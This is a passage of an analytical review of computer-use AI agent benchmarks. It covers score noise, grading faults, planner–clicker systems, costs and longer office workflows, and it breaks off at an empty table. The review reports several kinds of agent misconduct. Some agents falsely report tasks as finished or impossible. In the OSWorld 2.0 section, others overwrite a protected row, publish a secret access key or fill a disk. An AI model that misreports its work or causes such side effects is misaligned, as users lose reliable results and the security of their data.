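The 95% range is about two standard errors either side of the score, or roughly 76% to 84%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points (2.1 × √2), so a gap is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about 6 points or more. Claude Fable 5's 5.6-point lead over Holo3 is roughly at that threshold. The 2.6-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could easily be due to chance.

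This calculation is too cautious if the two models tend to fail on the same tasks. In that case, the comparison depends on how many tasks only one of them completed. Fable 5's lead amounts to about 20 tasks. If it completed 30 tasks that Holo3 failed, and Holo3 completed 10 that Fable 5 failed, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven well under 1% of the time. If the numbers were 60 and 40, the lead would be the same, but equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. Total scores can't distinguish these cases, but the maintainers publish recordings of the official runs, from which someone could count the tasks that only one model completed.

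There is also the question of how much a score changes when the same agent repeats the same tasks. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of completing task i, the standard deviation between runs is:

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n

The standard deviation between runs is 2.1 points for an agent with an 80% chance of completing each task, and zero for one that always completes the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest. Real agents fall in between. The standard deviation was 0.8 points across OpenCUA-32B's three runs and 2.2 points across Holo3's two, though two runs are too few to measure it properly.

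Most models ran only once, so the standard deviation of 0.0 listed for them in the official results doesn't show that they are consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50. The agent may have spoiled finished work with its extra steps, but ordinary variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

### Correct work marked as failure

Repeating a run doesn't correct errors in the script that checks it. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded runs that five tests had marked as failures. Of these, 57 were runs by three agents on OSWorld-Verified. Two AI models read every recording, and two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

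Ten of the 57 OSWorld failures (17.5%) were due to faults in the test. In eight, the agent completed the task in a valid way that the script did not accept. The other two tasks were broken; one required displaying the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

If this rate applied to every model, Holo3's score of 80.4% would rise to 83.8% (80.4 + 0.175 × 19.6) and Claude Fable 5's to 88.5%. Their order would stay the same, and the gap between them would shrink by a point. Weaker models would gain more because they have more failures to correct. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, would rise from 41.4% to about 52%.

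The rate probably differs between models, though. As agents improve, they complete the sound tasks, so faulty ones make up a growing share of the tasks they still fail. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, and Fable 5 failed only about 51 tasks in total. If few of those errors have since been repaired, they could account for a large part of its remaining failures, and a gap of a few points between leading models could depend on which of them happened to satisfy a faulty script.

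Other grading errors favour the agent. In one task, the user says a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little, but Epoch AI found that the script accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not estimate how many successes were undeserved. The corrected scores above are therefore not better estimates of what the models can do.

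The 17.5% is a rough estimate because it comes from 57 cases, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 10% and 29%. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 recordings that all four reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one AI model to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

Dong and colleagues looked for the first decisive mistake in each of the 122 genuine failures across all five tests. Only nine came from choosing the wrong position or control. In the largest group, 36 failures, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. In another 20, the agent kept returning to the same steps because it could not come up with a different plan. The reviewers agreed only moderately on these causes, but missed clicks were far from the main problem. This pattern is also consistent with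 the small gains that some agents got from extra steps.

### A small model at a low price

Holo3 is much smaller than one might expect from its score. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) introduced two versions, both of which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters, and the smaller, Holo3-35B-A3B, uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much computing each token takes.

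In its own tests, H Company got 78.85% on OSWorld-Verified with the larger version and 77.8% with the smaller. The official result for the smaller version is higher than both, at 80.4%, which is further evidence that a difference of two points means little.

H Company's *Holo3 35B A3B* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the base model. H Company trained it on examples of navigation and variations of them, and then with reinforcement learning. Some of the training took place in artificial business software in the form of websites. Coding agents built the websites from written specifications, along with tasks and scripts to check whether the tasks were completed. This gave the company a large supply of whole tasks with automatic rewards.

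Holo3's gain over its base model is hard to measure. Tencent's Hunyuan team measured the base model at 33.0% on OSWorld, but with a harness that probably understated its ability. H Company's previous generation, Holo2, had gained far less. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 37.7%, compared with 24.1% for the general Qwen3-VL model of the same size. At 30 billion parameters, Holo2 scored 37.4% and Qwen3-VL 36.6%, according to H Company. Specialised training doesn't reliably produce a gain as large as Holo3's, and both the better base model and the new training methods may have contributed to it.

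GPT-6 Astra costs about 25 times as much as the larger Holo3 for input tokens and 17 times as much for output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while LLM Reference, a directory of AI models, lists the larger Holo3 at $0.40 and $3.00. The smaller Holo3 costs about $1.80 per million output tokens.

The price per token doesn't by itself determine the cost per task, because models divide text and images into tokens differently and take different numbers of steps. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per successful task instead, but H Company has not published that figure for OSWorld.

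As a made-up example, suppose each attempt takes 500,000 input tokens, mostly for screenshots, and 10,000 output tokens. At these prices, an attempt costs $0.23 with the larger Holo3 and $5.50 with a model priced like Astra. Suppose also that the expensive model completes 86% of the tasks and Holo3 79%. The expensive model costs $5.27 more per attempt and prevents 7 failures in every 100, so preventing one failure costs about $75 (5.27/0.07). It is worth the money only if a failure does more damage than that. Holo3 would be the sensible choice for renaming files, but it might not be for paying invoices.

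A company can also run the smaller Holo3 on its own computers, because H Company has released the model's parameters. H Company's *Holo3.1*, from June 2026, added versions with as few as 0.8 billion parameters and compressed copies of the 35-billion-parameter model. H Company says a recent Mac with 36 gigabytes of memory can run a compressed copy. Running the model locally keeps screenshots of confidential work on the company's own computers, an advantage over remote models regardless of their price.

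H Company makes a stronger claim in its product announcement *Computer-use Agents* (16 July 2026). It argues that most rival services wrap a general model and hope that it clicks well enough, and it cites Holo3's 80.4% as evidence that a purpose-built model does better. But the evidence by that date favoured general models. Muse Spark 1.1 had a marginally higher official score, and Anthropic had reported 85.0% for Fable 5. Holo3's advantage was that it came close to these scores at a much lower price.

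Its successor, Holo4, is less narrowly specialised. Theillard (2026) announced it on 28 September 2026 for "generalist computer-use agents". Holo4 can write and run code and call other software as well as click and type, often within the same task.

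## A general planner with a specialised clicker

In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks on its own. With a small specialised model choosing where to click, it completed more than half. Comparing a general model's results with and without such help can show how much of its failure came from clicking.

### Dividing the work

In the simplest combined system, a general model is the planner and a specialised model is the clicker. Suppose the user wants to save a chart as an image:

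1. The harness sends the planner the task, a record of the earlier steps and the current screenshot.
2. The planner chooses the next action and describes it in words, such as "click the Export button at the top right of the chart window".
3. The harness sends the clicker this description and the same screenshot.
4. The clicker returns a point, such as (1184, 96).
5. The harness clicks there, takes a new screenshot and goes back to the planner.

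Key presses skip steps 3 and 4, because they need no position.

The clicker is usually given neither the user's task nor the earlier steps, so the planner's description has to contain everything needed to find the right element. If the screen has two Export buttons, "click Export" doesn't identify which one to click. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) therefore instructs its planner to describe what the element looks like and what should happen after the click.

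The click test OSWorld-G gives an idea of how much a poor description lowers a model's score. Each item is worded in two ways, and the second wording includes the knowledge of the program needed to follow the first. The clearer wording raised the score of GTA1-7B from 55.1% to 67.7% and that of Jedi-7B, a clicker from Salesforce and the University of Hong Kong, from 54.1% to 63.8%. A later and stronger model, MAI-UI-32B, still gained about 6 points, from 67.6% to 73.9%, according to the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025).

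A clicker may also be unable to report that an element is missing. OSWorld-G includes items whose target is not on the screen, and the correct response to these is to refuse. GTA1-7B got 0% of them right and Jedi-7B 7.4%, while the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro got 38.9%. GTA1's score is unsurprising, since it is prompted to output a pair of coordinates and was rewarded in training only for clicks inside a target. If the planner asks for an Export button that is hidden in a closed menu, GTA1 will click something else. The planner then has to work out from the next screenshot whether the clicker missed the button or the button was not on the screen.

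### What else changed besides the clicker

The table shows success rates on OSWorld-Verified. It combines official results from Yutori's copy with results that Savarese and colleagues report for other versions of GTA1.

| Planner | Clicker | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Code actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | None (o3 clicks) | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% | No |
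| o3 | Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% | No |
| o3 | GTA1-7B | – | 48.6% | 53.1% | Yes |
| o3 | GTA1-32B | – | – | 55.4% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-7B | – | – | 61.0% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-32B | – | – | 63.4% | Yes |

The 30-point rise from 23.0% to 53.1% can't be credited to GTA1-7B alone, because its harness also gave o3 some shortcut commands. One writes values straight into spreadsheet cells, which is probably why the official results list GTA1 as using code actions. Others open a program by name or highlight a phrase without dragging. The harness also prompted o3 to prefer keyboard shortcuts to clicks and to save files before finishing.

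GTA1 also samples eight proposed actions at each step, and a judge, which can be the planner itself, picks the best. This seems to matter little. On the original OSWorld with 100 steps, GTA1 scored 45.2% with eight proposals and 43.4% with one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The Jedi-7B result is better evidence, because that system had no code actions and still gained 28 points. It also scored higher with 15 steps than o3 alone did with 100. Most of the gain probably came from better clicking, though the prompts may have differed here too. A clean test would run o3 in the same harness with and without the clicker.

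OpenAI closed much of the same gap without a second model. On the original OSWorld, the o3 version of its Computer-Using Agent scored 42.9% with 200 steps, close to the 45.2% that GTA1-7B and o3 reached together with 100. So o3 scored low because it lacked a skill that training could add, not because of a fixed limit of general models.

Once a system has a decent clicker, a better planner helps more than a better clicker. With Jedi-7B as the clicker, replacing GPT-4o with o3 as the planner added 22 points. Replacing GTA1-7B with GTA1-32B as the clicker added only 2.3 points with o3 and 2.4 with GPT-5, although the larger clicker scores 13.5 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro.

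Wang, Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *MMBench-GUI*, that the clicker should be the primary component of any such system. In their tests, a better clicker with the same planner raised task success by 17.25 points, to 2.84 times its original level, which implies a rise from about 9% to 27%. A stronger planner with roughly the same clicking ability added only 3.58 points.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the gain depends on whether the planner or the clicker was weaker to begin with. GPT-4o hit under 3% of targets in *MMBench-GUI*'s click test, so almost any clicker would have been a large improvement. Adding a specialised clicker would be the wrong fix for a system that already clicks accurately but chooses the wrong buttons.

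### Searching a crowded screen

A planner can also help the clicker look in the right place. Li and colleagues built a search method for ScreenSpot-Pro, called ScreenSeekeR, in which GPT-4o guides the clicker. This raised OS-Atlas-7B's score from 18.9% to 48.1%, although GPT-4o scored only 0.8% on its own.

The search for a "delete file or folder" button goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o names areas that probably contain the button, such as the open file window. It also names likely neighbours, since a "delete" button often sits near a "new" button.
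2. OS-Atlas-7B finds each of these on the screenshot and draws a box around it.
3. The software enlarges small boxes into candidate areas, so that a slightly misplaced box doesn't cut off the target.
4. Each box then votes for the candidate areas that contain its centre, and votes near the middle of an area count for more.
5. Where two areas overlap heavily, the software drops the one with the lower score.
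6. It crops the screenshot to the best remaining area and repeats the process there. In this example, the search moves from the file window to the bar of buttons along its top.
7. Once the crop is small enough (1,280 pixels), OS-Atlas-7B looks for the button itself, and GPT-4o checks the answer. If GPT-4o rejects it, the search moves to the next area.

The weight of a vote in step 4 is:

s = exp(−((x′ − 0.5)² + (y′ − 0.5)²) / (2 × 0.3²))

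Here x′ and y′ are the coordinates of the box's centre within the area, on a scale from 0 to 1. A box in the middle has a weight of 1, one halfway from the middle to the left or right edge has 0.71, and one in a corner has 0.06. Without this weighting, large areas would tend to score highest because they contain more boxes, and the search would narrow slowly.

Cropping around OS-Atlas-7B's own first guess, with no planner, reached 40.2% accuracy, so GPT-4o's guidance added about 8 points. The repeated narrowing helped most. Accuracy fell to 41.9% when Li and colleagues kept only GPT-4o's first decision, but dropped by only 1.7 points when they left out the neighbours. Even the full method hit 22.4% of icons, compared with 64.1% of text targets.

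A second system gained even more from combining weaker models. *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) paired Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 2.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, with OS-Atlas-4B, which scored 3.7%. Together they scored 35.7%. Gemini rates nine regions of the screen for relevance and searches the best ones in more detail. OS-Atlas-4B proposes a point in each, and Gemini checks a small crop around it. DiMo-GUI, another method that needs no extra training, raised OS-Atlas-4B's score only to 10.6%, so Gemini's choice of regions and its checks probably contributed a good deal to the gain.

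By 2026, a single model could do a simple version of this search. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports that GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored 72.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro in one pass, and 80.3% when it first picked a region and then processed an enlarged crop of it.

### Thirty clicks in a row

Small differences in click accuracy matter a great deal on a long task. If 30 independent clicks must all succeed and the agent can't repair a miss, its chance of success is:

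- at 95% accuracy, 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%
- at 99% accuracy, 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

To finish 90% of such tasks, the model would need about 99.65% accuracy, or one miss in roughly 285 clicks.

Real agents break all of these assumptions. For example, they can repair misses. If an agent with 95% accuracy notices and corrects four-fifths of its misses, its effective accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 99%, and it finishes 74% of the tasks instead of 21%. Good checking can therefore improve reliability as much as a much more accurate clicker.

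Keyboard shortcuts and commands must also partly explain how o3 completed any tasks alone. In Mu and colleagues' test on office programs, o3 hit only 30% of its targets. At that rate, without correcting misses, it would hit even six targets in a row less than once in a thousand attempts.

Misses aren't independent. A clicker that doesn't recognise an icon will probably miss it every time. If every task has 30 clicks, and a clicker misses every click in a program that 5% of tasks use but none elsewhere, its click accuracy is 95% and it finishes 95% of tasks. Clustered misses therefore reduce the completion rate less than independent misses would, but they are harder to repair. A clicker that runs without randomness gives the same answer to the same screenshot and description, so the planner has to change its wording or find another route.

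*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that failed runs of the specialised model EvoCUA-8B had 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones, with many more repeated actions. The repetition suggests that the agent was often stuck, though failed runs may also have been longer because the tasks were harder.

An early miss can also lead to a series of bad decisions. In an example from Savarese and colleagues, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had to find a flight from Dublin to Vienna on a page where the departure airport was set to London Stansted. After several failed attempts to change that field, it started scrolling up and down the page to look for the flight.

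The calculation also leaves out wrong choices. Some failed runs in Wei and colleagues' study ended with the agent reporting that it had finished.

### After general models learned to click

The case for a separate clicker was strongest when general models could rarely click the right target. The table shows later official results on OSWorld-Verified, all with a limit of 100 steps.

| System | Date | Success rate | Code actions |
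|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-32B with GPT-5 | October 2025 | 63.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | October 2025 | 62.9% | No |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 66.0% | Yes |
| UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 67.1% | No |
| HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 74.5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | March 2026 | 72.1% | No |
| VLAA-GUI with Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 76.3% | Yes |
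| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 81.5% | Yes |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | 90.2% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | August 2026 | 86.0% | No |

By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone had caught up with the pair of GPT-5 and GTA1-32B. Claude Fable 5 alone later beat that pair by 23 points, but Fable is much newer than GPT-5, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Fable would benefit from a separate clicker.

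Agentic frameworks can still add a lot. Four that used Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 66.0% and 76.3%. Pointer Agent scored 9 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. The only system above Fable 5 is also a framework, although its 4-point lead could be due to chance. But the official results don't show which frameworks include a specialised clicker, and most allow code actions, so their gains could come from scripts, better prompts or extra checks rather than a clicker.

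In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the planner and found that neither of two specialised clickers did better than GPT-5.4 doing its own clicking.

If the clicker no longer improves the result, separating it from the planner has only disadvantages. *OmegaUse* (2026) says that errors build up from one component to the next and that such systems need a lot of manual engineering. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) adds that each extra component makes the system slower. Both papers describe a shift towards single models that plan and click.

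Apple researchers nevertheless split the work between a planner and a clicker in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry et al., October 2026). They argue that supervised training is enough to teach clicking, so developers can save expensive reinforcement learning for the planner. They trained an 8-billion-parameter planner on up to 512 virtual iPhones at once and left its 3-billion-parameter clicker unchanged. On UINavBench, a test with real iPhone apps, the planner's success rate rose from 16.7% to as much as 32.4%, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same role. The test has only 116 tasks, so this comparison is approximate.

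The small planner did much worse elsewhere. On iOSWorld, which uses artificial apps, its best version scored 9.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.5%. On Android apps, the planner scored 32.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.8%. For both tests, Duan and colleagues replaced their own clicker with Gemini 3.5 Flash because it gave better results. Their clicker also can't start a swipe from a chosen point, so Gemini handled all swipes. Dividing the work made training cheaper, but the best clicker was often a general model.

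### Paying for a large model only when needed

Cost may be a better reason to keep small models. Many clicks are easy, and a system could save money by sending only the hard ones to a large model.

*Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router that chooses a model for each action. The router first runs a small model and measures its confidence in its answer. If that confidence is too low for the estimated difficulty of the click, the router runs a large model instead. Risky actions, such as deleting files, go straight to the large model.

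Liu and colleagues project savings of up to 78% with almost no loss of accuracy, but they didn't run the system on computer tasks. They used a benchmark of text tasks to estimate how often the router would need the large model. The projected accuracy of 42.8% is also higher than the two models' scores allow. The small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hits 29.0% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets, and the large one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, hits 43.6%. If the router sends 10% of the clicks to the large model, accuracy can rise by at most 10 points, to 39.0%, even if the large model hits every one of them. The formula in the paper's appendix gives only 30.5% (0.9 × 29.0 + 0.1 × 43.6). The small model might improve if it could remember where buttons are from earlier sessions, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this for clicking.

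Wei and colleagues did measure the savings, on OSWorld, with a system that hands over whole steps instead of single clicks. A small model plans and clicks by default, while two even smaller programs monitor its recent reasoning and actions. If one program detects signs that the small model is stuck, a large model takes over. If the other detects that a significant part of the task is complete, the large model checks the work against the user's request.

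| Small model | Large model | Success rate | Cost per task | Steps by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | – | 43.3% | $0.022 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 30.8% | $0.018 | – |
| – | Kimi K2.5 | 60.1% | $0.132 | 100% |
| – | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | $0.881 | 100% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Kimi K2.5 | 59.3% | $0.078 | 62.6% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 | 39.4% |

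EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5 together cost 61% less than Kimi alone and completed about seven fewer tasks, though the difference in tasks completed could be due to chance. The pair costs about $0.19 more than EvoCUA-8B alone for each additional task it completes (0.029/0.149). Using Kimi alone instead of the pair costs about $4 more for each additional task (0.081/0.019), if Kimi alone really does complete more. These costs are estimates, because Wei and colleagues used the price of EvoCUA-8B's base model.

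Most of this supports using small models, whether specialised or not. Paired with Kimi, the general Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded about as often as the specialised EvoCUA-8B. EvoCUA-8B's specialised training reduced the number of steps that needed Kimi, which cut the cost by about a third. Choosing a cheaper large model saved far more. Kimi K2.5 alone cost 85% less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and completed slightly more tasks.

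## Unfamiliar and longer work

OSWorld has been public since 2024, so developers of both kinds of model can build training tasks that resemble it. A model that scores well on it may not do as well on a company's own work, which uses other websites and programs and often takes much longer.

### Risk checks on online shops

*RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,513 tasks drawn from the risk checks that Ant International, a payments company, runs on online trade. The agent looks up facts about merchants, products, customers or shipments on live websites and returns them in a fixed format. In one task, it cleans up the untidy name of a cargo ship, finds the ship on a tracking site and reports its last port and destination.

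Some tasks come with step-by-step instructions from experts. For 443 of these, the test also includes a version without the instructions. The websites can have pop-ups, slow pages and CAPTCHAs. An agent may take at most 20 steps.

| Model | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 32.4% |
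| BU-30B | Specialised | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | General | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 20.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | General | 2.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 1.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B | Specialised | 0.0% |
| ShowUI-2B | Specialised | 0.0% |

Apart from BU-30B, the specialised models completed almost none of the tasks. Size doesn't explain this. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model about as small as UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 20.2% of the tasks, while the much larger UI-TARS-72B completed none. However, the specialised models are older, and one general model, InternVL3.5-38B, did almost as badly.

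Chen and colleagues read the failed runs and found that the small specialised models usually chose a sensible subgoal but couldn't turn it into an action the harness could carry out. UI-TARS-1.5-7B kept calling a tool for slider puzzles on pages that had no puzzle. It also tried to click an element that didn't exist, and started a new search when it was already on the right page. ShowUI-2B tried to type invented text into elements that don't accept text. After an error message, both models tended to repeat a similar invalid action, and three failed actions in a row ended the run.

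### A foreign action format

These models had to use a format they had not learned. UI-TARS normally answers with a position on the screenshot. In RiskWebWorld, every clickable element has a number, and the model replies with a JSON action such as `{"click": {"index": 35}}`. The test therefore does not use grounding, the main skill models learn from screen training.

This weakens one of Chen and colleagues' conclusions, that the scale of the underlying model matters more than skill at locating things on a screen. Scale clearly helped within the Qwen3-VL family. But the test can't show how much that skill matters, because it doesn't require models to locate anything by position.

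A familiar format would probably have raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score, but not to Gemini's level. In ComponentBench it ran in its own harness and still completed only 12.6% of much shorter web tasks. Most of the general models handled the unfamiliar format by following the prompt. A company that already has a harness needs a model that can adapt to it this way, so UI-TARS's failure matters in practice even if it is weak evidence of how well the model operates a screen.

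BU-30B, however, had been trained on the format. Chen and colleagues took their prompt from a harness made by Browser Use, which also developed BU-30B by training Qwen3-VL-30B on data from that harness. To find out how much BU-30B relied on the familiar wording, they ran it again with a shorter prompt.

| Model | Full prompt | Short prompt | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B (base of BU-30B) | 24.2% | 21.8% | 90% |
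| BU-30B | 32.4% | 15.9% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.2% | 17.5% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on the company's tasks | 36.4% | 32.3% | 89% |

BU-30B beat its base model by 8.2 points, or about 124 tasks, with the full prompt, but trailed it by 5.9 points with the short one. Because the test had 1,513 tasks, neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

The full prompt makes the model write down its reasoning, an assessment of its last action, what it needs to remember and its next goal. The short prompt keeps only the memory note and the action. BU-30B may have come to depend on writing out the omitted fields. Its base model lost only 2.4 points from the same change, so any such dependence came from the tuning.

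The last row of the table is evidence against Chen and colleagues' suspicion that specialised training in general makes models brittle in this way. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning on 640 other tasks from the same company, always with the full prompt. It overtook BU-30B, which has almost four times as many parameters, and kept most of its gain under the short prompt, although the work was no longer unfamiliar to it. For a company with a steady supply of similar tasks, training a small model on them may be a better choice than buying a ready-made specialised one.

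### Where the best general models stopped

Even the best models failed half of the RiskWebWorld tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 69.8% of the customs checks, which name the website to use. It scored 39.1%, the highest of any model, on checks of shops' payment methods, which involve exploring several unfamiliar sites.

In one failed run, a shipping website blocked Gemini 3 Pro, which then tried the backup site in its instructions. The backup led to a "page not found" error, and Gemini didn't look for a third site. In another run, Qwen3.5-397B reached the right pages of a shop but couldn't combine clues from different pages into a correct answer. Chen and colleagues present these as the typical limits of strong models, but they did not count how often each occurred. The 20-step limit also leaves few steps for trying other sites.

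### Office work across several programs

Most RiskWebWorld tasks stay inside a browser. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work that moves between programs, such as taking figures from an Excel file and emailing them. Language models wrote tasks for 16 occupations, from accountant to software engineer, and four people removed the unclear ones. The remaining 181 tasks cover 17 Windows programs, and 78% involve at least two programs.

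The table gives the share of tasks completed in full from screenshots alone. The combined systems use UI-TARS-1.5-7B to choose where to click.

| System | One program | Several programs | Several programs, with decisions on the way | Impossible tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.6% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
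| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent S3 with Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Agent S3 with Qwen3-VL-Plus | 17.9% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| UiPath with Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 4.6% |

Adding Agent S3 and its specialised clicker raised Qwen3-VL-Plus from one completed task to 13, but did not change the total for Gemini 3 Flash, which could already click fairly well. UiPath's credit came mostly from the 12 impossible tasks, because it often reported that a task could not be finished, whether or not that was true.

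Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero is hard to believe as a measure of its ability, since the same model completed 62.9% of OSWorld-Verified. Li and colleagues gave all the general models one action format, and a coordinate-frame error would produce scores like this. But Claude did hardly better when it also received a text outline of the screen, so such an error may not be the whole explanation. Gemini's results are more informative. With the text outline, Gemini 3 Flash reached 20.4%, the best score in the study.

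Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, so Li and colleagues also compared tasks of similar length. The completion rate was 46.2% for single-program tasks that needed at least 10.9 actions on average, and 14.3% for multi-program tasks that needed at least 11.3. Switching between programs seems difficult in itself, but the groups may have been small, because 6 successes out of 13 and 1 out of 7 would give these percentages.

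The step budgets were also tight, allowing only 38% to 55% more actions than the minimum an expert would need, so a few mistakes could use them up. The limits probably weren't the main cause of failure, though. Each task has about five checkpoints, and on tasks with several programs, 82% of Gemini 3 Pro's runs had already missed one of the first three. Common problems included opening files with Chinese names and carrying information from one program to the next.

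### Workflows that take people over an hour

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 far longer workflows. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one, 48 times as long as for a task in the original OSWorld. The workflows use ordinary desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, including a bank, an email service and a team chat.

One workflow begins with the request to submit an expenses claim. The agent has to:

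- read the company's guidelines to find the right account codes
- collect receipts from email and match them to charges at the bank
- find the employee's details in an old report
- take account of a new email that arrives while it is working
- ask the user about a discrepancy in the records before it submits the claim.

A language model plays the user and can answer questions about the task.

The graders check an average of 27 points per workflow. According to Epoch AI, an agent fully completes a workflow only if it passes all of them, while the partial score gives weighted credit for each point passed. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with a partial score of 54.8%, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the workflows. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and fully completed 13.0%.

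Opus 4.8 passed every check on a fifth of the workflows. An agent with an independent 55% chance of passing each of 27 checks would pass them all only about once in ten million attempts (0.55²⁷). Opus 4.8 must therefore complete some workflows correctly and get much less far on others, so a partial score of 55% doesn't mean that a typical workflow is half finished.

Completion rates fell sharply as workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models XLANG Lab compared finished any workflow that takes a person over 163 minutes.

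Allowing more steps raised partial scores more than completion rates. When Opus 4.7 could take 500 steps instead of 300, its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, but it completed only one more workflow. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of workflows whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

### Lost constraints and missing checks

XLANG Lab concludes from reading the runs that the agents could mostly operate the programs and write code, but lost track of the task as a whole. In a purchase-order workflow, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is busy with another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 overlooked one manager's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows.

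Agents also guessed when they should have asked. In one workflow, an application for a student visa document, the proof of funds was missing. The weaker agents submitted the form without it, although they could have asked the simulated user.

Many agents didn't check their work before they submitted it. On the expenses claim, one agent read the rules on account codes and compared the bank charges, then submitted a report that still had errors and missing details. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The completion rates rule out the possibility that this share was low because they made few mistakes.

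Misplaced clicks still caused some failures. On a hotel booking page, an advertisement moves around the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. The agent locates the button correctly in the screenshot, so better grounding would not help. It needs to act faster or predict the movement. Only 6 of the 108 workflows have screens that keep changing like this.

These findings come from reading runs, mostly one per model and workflow, and the categories overlap. For example, an agent that misses a chat message has both lost a constraint and failed to check. The findings still agree with those of Dong and colleagues, who analysed failed runs on five earlier tests and traced few failures to clicking the wrong place.

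OSWorld 2.0 is also only partly a test of operating a screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to other software, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between these and the GUI. In about a third of their runs, these two models bypassed the interface that a user would see. Some shortcuts and oversights had side effects that the completion score does not measure. For example, one agent uploaded a project as requested and published a secret access key along with it. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a computer with 398 megabytes free and filled the disk.

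### Scores since June

General models improved quickly in the following months, but the newer scores are hard to compare because XLANG Lab released a revised set of tasks on 8 August and some developers used only part of it. The table combines results from the original paper, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* results page and Steel.dev. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped to build the test, and Steel.dev tracks scores that developers publish. The table also includes the two specialised models with published results.

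| Model | Kind | Full completion | Partial score | Tasks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
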